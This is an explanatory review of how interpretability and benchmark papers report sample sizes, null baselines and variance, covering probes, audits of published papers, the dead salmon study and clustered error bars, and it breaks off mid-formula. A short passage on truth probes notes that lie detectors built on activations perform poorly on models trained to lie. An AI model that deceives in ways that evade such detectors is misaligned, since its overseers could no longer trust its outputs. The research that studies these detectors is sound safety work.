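# Sample sizes, null baselines and variance in interpretability papers: what is left out and how to report it

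## The claims interpretability papers make and the numbers behind them

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network. The field exists because nobody designs a network's internal workings by hand. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

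Interpretability papers report findings such as "this layer represents whether a sentence is true". Such a finding is a measurement, and its worth depends on the number of cases behind it (the sample size), the score the same method gets where there is nothing to find (the null baseline), and how much the result would change if someone repeated the work (the variance). Published papers often leave out one or more of these numbers. Barez and colleagues note a recent push within the field for falsifiable and reproducible claims, but claims are hard to falsify or reproduce when these numbers are missing.

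### What researchers measure inside a network

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The weights are the numbers that determine how a layer changes its input. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers each layer outputs for a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers picture that list as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and when they write that a "direction" represents a concept, they mean a direction in that space.

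Early work studied neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the results were disappointing because a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Much of the later work therefore looks for directions or groups of components. Five kinds of result are relevant to this report.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. For example, they feed the network sentences they know to be true or false, save the activation at one layer for each sentence, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activation. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a fitted coefficient, adds the results, and outputs "true" if the total exceeds a threshold. A typical claim is "layer 12 represents whether a statement is true". A successful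 probe shows only that the information is present at that layer, not that the network uses it.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one particular output. For an image, the scores make a saliency map, a picture with the important pixels highlighted. A typical claim would be "The classifier recognised this fish by the fingers holding it." Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that do identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen in the photographs.

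A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation of another network as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called latents, or features. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and names the feature, which leads to claims like "feature 2,301 stands for bridges".

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out some behaviour. They look for it by switching components off, or by replacing their activations with those from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour persists. A typical claim is that twenty specific components supply the name "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

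A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it is running, to change what it writes. A common way to make one is to subtract the average activation on rude texts from the average on polite texts. Researchers then claim that adding this vector makes the model more polite.

### Four questions for one number

The invented claim "a probe at layer 12 detects false statements with 87% accuracy" resembles a published result. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained a linear probe at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B on simple statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". They then tested it on replies that the model produced in role-play, some of them lies, and got 94% accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this figure in a sentence that omits the number of cases and the spread.

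Readers can ask four questions about such a number: how many cases it comes from and of what kind, what it is compared with, whether other data would give the same result, and how much it varies. A bad answer to any one can leave the claim unsupported even when the other three are good.

What an accuracy figure shows depends on the number and kind of test cases. Eighty-seven per cent may mean 26 statements out of 30, and a probe with a long-run accuracy of only 75% would do that well about one time in ten. A thousand test statements that all read "The city of X is in Y" support a claim about cities and countries, but give little support to one about truth. In the real study, Bürger and colleagues used 26 role-play scenarios in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without, and generated four replies to each version, for a total of 208. The first author sorted these by hand. The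 94% refers only to the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies, which are half of the total. All of this is in the paper, and it means that the 94% shows the probe does well on clear-cut replies from 26 situations. Since replies to the same situation probably resemble one another, those 104 replies carry less information than 104 unrelated ones would.

A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 870 of 1,000 test statements are false, a rule that calls everything false scores 87% without using the activations. That is a chance baseline, the score from guessing, and it is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements. A null baseline is the score that the same method gets where the claimed structure is absent, for example on a network of the same design with random weights. It is usually higher than chance, because even random weights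 pass along some information about which words were in the sentence, and a probe can use it. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, reports that probes decode significant information from random features. If the true and false statements are balanced and the probe gets 87% on the trained network and 86% on a random one, it beats chance by 37 points but the null baseline by only one. That is very little support for the claim that training produced a representation of truth, however large the test set was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found this pattern in probes for sentiment on the language model BERT, where every layer beat guessing but none was statistically distinguishable from randomised networks.

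A probe can have ten thousand test cases, a wide lead over a random network and the same score at every retraining, and still fail on other kinds of data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two existing truth probes and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways", including on sentences containing "not". Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation for the failure on negation. They model a statement's activation as a topic average plus components along two directions, t_G and t_P. The component along t_G changes sign between true and false statements. The component along t_P does too, but its sign also flips when the statement is negated. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P, so its ability to separate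 true from false negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is zero if the two vectors are equally long.

Other changes have the same effect as negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how well true and false statements could be separated using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On a standard set of statements, three methods reached at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as typos, odd word order or translation made the sentences less like ordinary training text. Haller and colleagues had retrained their probes on the altered sentences, so a mismatch between training and test data does not explain the drop. They attribute it to the model's representations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving changed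 the model instead of the sentences. Detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on 13 models that had learned to lie in training.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work which found that probes trained on one dataset lose around 25% of accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 varied datasets gives results that carry over. Because generalization depends on the training data, it is worth asking what a probe was trained on.

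Finally, accuracy can vary between training runs. Bürger and colleagues trained each of their four methods 100 times, each time on a different random sample of the training data. Their own method averaged 93.8% with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 8, and a method that learns without labels averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 12. If the scores of that last method follow a bell curve, about one training run in eight will reach 87% or more. A researcher who trained it once and happened to get 87% could report that score in good faith, using the same test cases and baseline as everyone else, but most people who repeated the work would get a lower score.

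### The statistical terms

Researchers usually use only a few tools to quantify these uncertainties. Most examples in the table assume a probe that gets 87 of 100 test statements right.

| Term | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | How far an estimate typically lands from the true value because the sample is finite. For an accuracy p on n independent cases it is √(p(1−p)/n). | 87 out of 100 gives 3.4 percentage points; 870 out of 1,000 gives 1.1. |
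| Confidence interval | A range from a procedure that catches the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Often close to the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. | 87 out of 100 gives roughly 80% to 94%. |
| p-value | The probability of a result at least this strong if there were nothing to find. | A probe that flips coins gets 60 or more out of 100 about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 has p ≈ 0.03. |
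| Bootstrap | Draw a new set of cases from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times to see how far it moves. | One redraw of the 100 statements gives 84%, the next 90%; the spread of all the redraws estimates the standard error. |
| Jaccard index | The size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union: 0 for no overlap, 1 for identical sets. | Two runs each name 10 components and share 6, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. |

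We include the Jaccard index because some results are sets rather than scores. A circuit is a set of components, so the natural way to check whether a second attempt found the same circuit is to compare the two sets.

People misread p-values more than anything else in the table. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were nothing to find, a result at least this strong would occur 3% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 3% chance of being false. Researchers have to choose a null hypothesis that defines "nothing to find", and the p-value depends on that choice. A probe can have a tiny p-value against coin flips and an unimpressive one against a random network, so readers can't interpret a p-value without knowing its null.

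A paper should also state which source of variation its error bar covers. The ±1.5 points in *Truth is Universal* cover variation in which statements the probe was trained on, but not in which 104 replies it was tested on. By the formula in the table, that second source amounts to about 2.4 points, and more if the probe tends to get replies to the same scenario right or wrong together.

### The dead salmon

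The favorite borrowed example in this literature comes from neuroscience. In a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues described putting one dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person must be feeling, and compared the scanner signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

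A scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and the standard analysis runs a separate statistical test on each. At p < 0.001, a common threshold at the time, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity, which appeared to show that the fish was responding to photographs.

The first analysis did not correct for the number of tests. A threshold of 0.001 allows one false alarm per thousand tests, so 8,064 tests on pure noise should give about eight. Neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false alarms form clusters that look like anatomy. Bennett and colleagues repeated the comparison with two standard corrections. One limits the probability of any false alarm across all the tests (the family-wise error rate), and the other limits the expected share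 of false alarms among the significant results (the false discovery rate). Neither correction left any significant voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%.

None of this was new statistics, and every major software package for brain scans already included the corrections. Bennett, Baird and colleagues later wrote the study up as a journal article under the same title, and there they counted how many researchers used them. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 did. At one conference poster session it was 9 of 42. (The poster and the article disagree on the salmon's own sample size: 15 photographs in one, 48 in the other.)

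The dead salmon was in effect a null baseline, and it made the point more clearly than a formula could because everyone knew the right answer in advance. A dead fish cannot respond to human emotion, so whatever the analysis found had to come from the analysis itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name "dead salmon" for any interpretability method that still returns an explanation when the network under study contains no relevant mechanism.

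## What audits found missing from published papers

After scanning their salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted how many published brain-scan studies had corrected for multiple tests. Researchers have since made similar counts for papers on artificial intelligence. To audit a set of papers this way, they answer a fixed list of questions about each one and count the answers. The people who read and label the papers are called coders.

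An audit is a measurement, so it needs the same scrutiny as a probe's accuracy. If the auditor picked papers to illustrate a problem, the count can't show how common the problem is. A second coder might also classify the same papers differently. Auditors usually check this with kappa, which takes the share of papers on which two coders agree and corrects it for the agreement they would reach by guessing: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by guessing, and 1 means they agree on every paper.

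### Benchmark papers

The most thorough audits concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. A benchmark score, like a probe's accuracy, is usually the share of correct answers on a finite number of cases, so it needs the same kind of error bar.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS (2018 to 2024) and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (2020 to 2024). A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 articles, GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. One reviewer filled in a questionnaire for each paper, including a question about the statistical methods used to aggregate and compare results. A second reviewer sorted the answers into categories, and the first checked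 the sorting.

Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare models. The other 374 or so don't show whether a gap between two models, say 71% versus 73%, is more than noise.

The usual formulas for error bars also assume that the questions are a random draw from all the questions the benchmark stands for, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their content. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and a further 27.0% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark reusing questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score does not predict how a model would do with larger numbers, and an ordinary error bar would not account for that.

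The finding that most of these papers lack statistics is safe, even if the exact figure of 16% isn't. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers, so on a yes/no question 0.524 would mean that the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The question about statistics may have been easier or harder than average. That average agreement is mediocre, but reviewers would have had to overlook the statistics in about 150 papers for the true share to reach one half.

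The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialised venues, and it stops in 2024. GPT-4o mini may also have wrongly excluded relevant papers. On a test set of 50 papers, it got an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of relevant papers it kept with the share of kept papers that were relevant.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older and smaller audit of a similar question, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, giving priority to benchmarks in common use. Sixteen were for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) and eight were for other systems. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately, then agreed on a final score. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise.

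The 24 benchmarks averaged 5.62 out of 15 for reporting statistical significance. According to Reuel and colleagues, the developers of 14 of them neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported the significance or uncertainty of their results. If those 14 all scored zero, the other ten must have averaged about 13.5, so the average is probably low because most developers did nothing, while the rest did it well.

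Ten out of 24 is 42%, far above the 16% in the later review, but the two figures measure different things and don't show a decline between 2024 and 2025. Reuel and colleagues gave credit for repeated runs as well as for statistics, looked at websites and code as well as papers, and chose prominent benchmarks. The 42% also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Some benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the papers they reviewed made a comparison with one. Claims that a model is "superhuman" depend on this baseline, and an error bar on the model's score is of little use if the human score came from a few people the reader knows nothing about. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from evaluations of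 foundation models, using a framework based on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

### Interpretability papers

Audits of work on the insides of language models are much smaller, and each looks at a narrow set of omissions.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examined papers that test whether an SAE latent matters by switching it off and measuring how much the model's output changes. A latent is often active on dozens or hundreds of tokens in a modest collection of text, so the experimenter has to choose where to measure. The convention is to choose the token where the latent is most active. Because the activity levels come from the SAE under test, experimenters comparing two SAEs can end up measuring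 nearly the same latent at different tokens. Noël's experiments suggest that this difference in tokens causes much of the apparent disagreement between SAEs.

He then checked five papers published between 2023 and 2026, including two well-known Anthropic studies, to see whether they state which token they used and whether they adjust the effect for the size of the intervention. None reports the adjustment in the form he recommends, though he notes that one normalises along a different axis. He also writes that none reports its choice of token, but his table lists one of the Anthropic studies, by Templeton and colleagues (2024), as using "one curated token". By a strict count, four of the five omit the choice of token.

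Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, and Noël doesn't give one. He also lists four papers that he considered but excluded because they measure something else, for example by switching off several latents at once, so readers can judge which papers should count. AI agents helped to read the papers, and he says he confirmed each paper's method against the original.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked instead for unstated identification assumptions. An identification assumption, a concept from economics, is a condition that has to hold before data can support a causal conclusion. Suppose researchers switch off twenty components and a model stops supplying the name "Mary" at the end of the sentence about Mary and John. To conclude that these components are the mechanism, they have to assume that the intervention disturbed nothing else and that no other route through the network does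 the same job. Leaving such assumptions unstated causes a similar problem to omitting a null baseline, because readers can't tell what result would have counted against the claim.

Their leading example is a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this kind of sentence in the small language model GPT-2. Lin and Liu point out that the study does not state the assumptions behind this claim. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing activations along a chosen direction can change a model's behaviour as expected even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction.

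In the first of their two main audits, Lin and Liu chose ten papers to cover several methods and venues, and a single coder searched the main texts. No paper had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four stated none. None of the ten included a test that could have falsified the causal claim, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part. The two that kept validation separate from causal support were both critiques of interpretability methods.

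None of the ten papers has a dedicated section, but that is a high bar because such sections are a convention from another discipline. The number with no statement at all, four out of ten, is a fairer measure of what is missing. Lin and Liu say that their sample is small and was chosen deliberately, so it cannot show how common the problem is in the wider literature.

The second audit covered 30 papers. Two coders worked from each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and found no dedicated section in any of them. But abstracts don't list section headings, so the coders would probably have found close to zero even if every paper had such a section. This part of the audit therefore fails the dead salmon standard, and its 0 out of 30 doesn't show that the papers lack such a section. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts because readers see them first, but warn that the counts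 don't come from coding full texts.

The other counts from the 30 papers are uncertain for a different reason, which is that the coders often disagreed. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that used a validation score in place of stated assumptions when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them the other way. Kappa on this question was 0.43. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed on only 57% of papers (kappa 0.26), and when another coder later went over the same records, kappa against the settled labels was 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. That may be partly right, but vague coding rules or abstracts with too little information would produce the same disagreement, and the audit provides no way to separate these explanations.

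Of the 30 papers, all six on SAEs relied on a validation score in this way under the stricter count, but only two of the seven on activation patching (replacing a network's activations with those from another input) did. This difference may be worth following up with full texts. Lin and Liu suggest that well-publicised failures of patching have made its users more careful.

Automated interpretability scores have been reviewed, but no audit has counted what papers leave out when reporting them. To produce such a score, one language model describes an SAE feature from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The score measures how accurate those predictions are. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) call their first appendix a survey of how researchers evaluate SAEs, but it is a narrative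 review with no defined sample of papers and no coding of their contents.

The appendix still usefully lists choices that earlier work has linked to the score, including the size of the SAE, the layer it reads, the models that write and score the descriptions, the wording of the prompts, and the choice of example texts. If the model writing the descriptions is given only the texts where a feature is most active, it writes a concise description that misses the feature's weaker uses. In their own experiments, van der Ben and colleagues found that choices like these changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. A paper that doesn't report them is therefore hard to compare with any other, but the appendix doesn't show how many papers leave them out.

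### Explanations of genomic models

The largest survey of interpretability practice covers genomics, where biologists train neural networks to predict, for example, which stretches of DNA a protein will attach to. They then use feature attribution and similar methods to ask which letters of the DNA mattered. Zhou, Huang and Li (*Position*, 2026) searched abstracts in Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to extract the same information from each paper's full text.

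In 86% of the papers, the authors used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the explanations made sense, while 2.81% (about 100 papers) tested them with laboratory experiments. In most papers, the authors reported one to three cases where an explanation matched known biology and typically did not say whether they had looked at others or whether any had failed.

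Three successes are impressive in a sample of three. But if a method finds the right stretch of DNA only 5% of the time, a researcher who looks at 60 sequences can still expect three good examples to print.

Zhou and colleagues showed that this is a practical risk. They applied five explanation methods to three networks that predict where five proteins attach to DNA. Their data included more than 88,000 sequences with known attachment sites. For each explained sequence, they measured the overlap between the true site and the stretch the method ranked as most important, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On one of the networks, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for the protein CTCF, which they included as an easy case. For two harder proteins, SP1 and TBP, most sequences scored close to zero with every method, although successful examples were still easy to find.

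The methods also disagreed with one another. For every pair of methods, the average Jaccard index between their 20 highest-ranked positions was below 0.5. Readers of the 86% of papers that used only one method would rarely see such a disagreement.

One of the census's search terms was "attention mechanism", also the name of a standard component of language models, so the search probably caught some papers whose authors built a model with attention but explained very little. To check the coding, one author reviewed the language model's output for 100 random papers and agreed with it 98% of the time, but reviewing answers that are already filled in tends to give higher agreement than coding from scratch. A 2% error rate would hardly affect the 86%. But it would amount to about 70 of the 3,575 papers, and only about 100 had laboratory tests, so the 2.81% is much less certain than its two decimal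 places suggest.

### How strong the evidence is

The table lists each omission with the evidence for it. "Strength" means how well the evidence shows that the omission is common, not how much damage it does.

| What is missing | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in language-model benchmark papers | Bean and colleagues: missing from 84% of 445 papers | Strong for six conferences up to 2024; most papers had one main reviewer |
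| Both repeated runs and any report of uncertainty, in AI benchmarks | Reuel and colleagues: 14 of 24 benchmarks | Moderate; at least two reviewers each, but a small sample of mostly prominent benchmarks |
| Adequate documentation of human baselines | Wei and colleagues: review of 113 baselines | Moderate for the general problem; no rate given here |
| Cases examined and cases that failed, in genomic interpretability | Zhou and colleagues: most of 3,575 papers report one to three successes | Moderate; a very large sample, but a language model did the coding |
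| The token at which researchers switched off an SAE latent | Noël: four of five papers | Weak as a rate; good evidence that prominent papers omit it |
| Any statement of identification assumptions | Lin and Liu: four of ten papers | Weak; one coder and papers chosen on purpose |
| A section on identification assumptions | Lin and Liu: none found for 30 papers | Very weak; coders did not read the full texts |
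| Settings behind automated interpretability scores | van der Ben and colleagues: narrative review | None for a rate |
| Sample sizes, training seeds or null baselines in papers on the insides of language models | Not counted in the interpretability audits above | Prevalence unknown |

The last row matters most for interpretability. None of these interpretability audits counts how many papers on language models state their number of prompts or features, repeat the work with a different training seed, or report a null baseline. The 16% figure comes from benchmark papers. Many interpretability researchers publish at the same conferences and may well have similar habits, but that is a guess. An interpretability paper can also fail in ways that a benchmark paper can't, for example by leaving out the score on a random network.

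The interpretability audits don't show whether journals do better than conferences or preprints, because Lin and Liu mixed conference papers, workshop papers, preprints and Anthropic's web publication, and Zhou and colleagues pooled everything their search returned. Venue could make a large difference. Bennett and colleagues found, in their neuroscience count, that correction for multiple tests was far more common in the journal than at the poster session.

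### Not reported and not done

All of these auditors worked from published material, so they can't distinguish a team that ran a control without reporting it from one that never ran it. Noël, who is the most explicit about this, expects that several of the five research groups applied controls without describing them. He admits that an earlier draft of his own paper used the most active token without saying so, because it "did not look like a choice". Other auditors are less careful with their wording. Reuel and colleagues write that developers "did not perform" repeated evaluations, but their evidence is that they found no sign of any in the public material.

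Work that a paper doesn't mention may have been done but not reported, or never done, and which is more likely depends on what is missing. Researchers always switch off a latent at some token, so a paper that doesn't name the token has left out something they did. Most authors who show only successes have probably seen failures too, because it is hard to pick out three good explanations without seeing some bad ones. The 86% of genomics papers that report a single method are more likely to reflect the work accurately, because a team that applied three methods would normally mention it.

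Readers can sometimes calculate the error bars a paper leaves out. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, the standard error can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of independent questions. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching, the usual scoring of this kind, for at least part of their score. Many of those papers lack error bars only because nobody did this simple calculation, and a reader can still do it if the paper gives the number of questions.

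The spread between repeated runs can't be calculated from a single run. If the authors ran their experiment five times and published the average, they can add the spread to the next version of the paper. If they ran it once, more runs are needed, and Bean and colleagues accept that computing confidence intervals can be too expensive for some benchmarks. Outsiders who want to repeat the experiment need working code. Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of their 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results.

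## Reporting how many: prompts, features, models and runs

An error bar depends on the number of independent cases, which may be far smaller than the number of prompts. For example, 1,000 prompts made by filling 50 sentences with 20 city names each largely repeat one another. And if all 1,000 were run on a single model, a claim about language models in general rests on one case.

### What n counts

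The unit of analysis is whatever a second team would need new examples of to check the claim. A claim about false statements needs new statements, while a claim about language models needs other models.

| Claim | What n counts | Other counts the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects false statements | Statements, or templates if the statements share them | Topics; statements used for training |
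| Feature 2,301 stands for bridges | Texts examined | How the authors chose the texts |
| Most features of this SAE have a clear meaning | Features inspected | Features available; raters |
| Twenty components supply the name "Mary" | Prompts or templates | Components searched |
| A steering vector makes the model more polite | Prompts | Replies per prompt; raters |
| Language models represent truth along a direction | Models | Training seeds; model families; prompts per model |
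| A model can carry out this cyberattack | Attempts | Different target networks |

Most papers make several of these claims, so they need several counts. Suppose researchers train an SAE with 16,384 features on one model, inspect 50 of them, and have three people rate each one as clear or unclear. They report that 45 of the 50 (90%) are clear. For that claim, n is 50 rather than 150, because the three ratings of each feature are repeated measurements of the same feature. For a claim that SAEs in general have clear features, n is 1, because the researchers trained only one SAE.

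If the authors drew the 50 features at random, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The interval would be almost the same for an SAE with a million features, because precision depends on the number of features inspected and hardly at all on the fraction inspected. If the authors picked 50 that looked interesting, no formula gives a valid interval for the rest. A paper therefore needs to state how many features were available, how many the authors inspected and how they chose them. Readers also need the first of these numbers to correct for how many components the authors searched, as Bennett and colleagues did with the salmon's voxels.

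### A thousand prompts from one model

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what we can infer about other models from a finding about one trained model. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Testing more prompts reduces uncertainty about how one instance behaves, but gives no information about instances that differ in any of these three.

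Attention heads are model components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Trott's case study looks at heads that attend mainly to the token just before, which he calls 1-back heads. He searched for them in Pythia, a family of open models, using nine training seeds (runs that differ in their random starting point) at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. He measured each of the 36 trained models at 16 points during training, on ten English stories of about 1,000 words.

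The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The layer they appeared in was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

A researcher with one copy of that model could have found the head in layer 3, confirmed it on a million prompts, and still been wrong about its layer in the next copy. Testing a second seed could have overturned the claim. More stories would have added almost nothing, since Trott found that the heads behaved much the same across the ten tested.

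The 36 models share one training set and one basic design, so they support claims about Pythia better than claims about language models in general. Trott chose a simple kind of head because he reasoned that if findings carry over anywhere, they should do so here. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions.

Trott acknowledges a practical obstacle: few developers release several seeds of the same model, though Pythia and OLMo 2 are exceptions. Researchers with only one model can still publish a sound result if they limit the claim to that model. To claim more, they should specify what they expect to carry over to other models. Trott's candidates include a component's function, its position, when it develops in training and how it connects to other components. His data support a general claim about timing much better than one about position.

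### Prompts that share a template

Within one model, the most common problem with sample size is that prompts resemble each other. If a probe misclassifies "The city of Bhopal is in India", it will probably also misclassify "The city of Lyon is in France", so the second prompt adds less evidence than an independent prompt would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose every template has m prompts. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates instead of within them. It is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if all prompts from one template come out alike. Then

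design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 50 templates, 20 prompts each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts carry the information of 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 6.7, about 2.6. An accuracy of 87% that seemed good to within 2.1 points either way is good only to within 5.4.

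The next table spends the same 1,000 prompts in different ways, again with ρ = 0.3.

| Templates × prompts each | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin on 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.2 | 455 | ±3.1 points |
| 50 × 20 | 6.7 | 149 | ±5.4 points |
| 10 × 100 | 30.7 | 33 | ±11.5 points |

Writing more prompts for the same templates soon stops helping. If results for prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size with 50 templates can never exceed 50 / 0.3, or about 167, however many prompts each template gets.

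An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for model evaluations, Miller (2024) computed standard errors on three benchmarks with and without grouping related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the standard error was 1.88 times as large when he grouped the translations of each problem, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. Grouping made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H.

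The correction can increase the uncertainty of a published result. The lie-detection probe described earlier averaged 93.8% on 104 replies from 26 scenarios. If ρ was 0.3 there as well, four replies per scenario give a design effect of 1.9, which raises the standard error from about 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Authors who have the individual scores don't need to guess ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

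SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on prompt i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same template. If scores on prompts from the same template tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

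This works badly with few templates, because a handful of groups is too few to show how much groups vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect using a small maths model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school maths problem. It repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions and compared the scores. The standard deviation across samples was 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10, so with 10 templates two equally good models could easily differ by ten points.

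The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide with 10 templates as with 100, but it contained the right score only 51% of the time with 10, compared with 99% with 100. Resampling whole templates, a bootstrap version of the clustered standard error, raised the 51% only to 85%. Qiu reached 93% by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The same correction reached only 76% when he counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so it is safest for plain accuracy.

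The correlation differed greatly between benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for the maths variants, but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. With 20 items per group, those values give design effects of about 15 and 1.7, so authors can't use one standard value for every benchmark. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark, or from a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. The estimate is specific to the model as well as the benchmark, so it may differ for another model.

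### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. He suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, next to the number of questions and groups.

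Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many evaluations are too small for this. Specialised benchmarks often have only tens of questions, because each takes an expert to write. If a model answers every question correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the result were certain. If it answers nearly all of them correctly, the interval can extend past 100%. The paper shows both failures on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. In simulations where the true accuracy was known, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

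For a simple proportion they recommend the Wilson interval, among others. It contains every true accuracy p that would make the observed accuracy p̂ unsurprising, meaning that the two differ by at most z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%. The spread comes from the candidate p instead of from p̂, so it doesn't vanish when p̂ is 0 or 1. Solving for p gives

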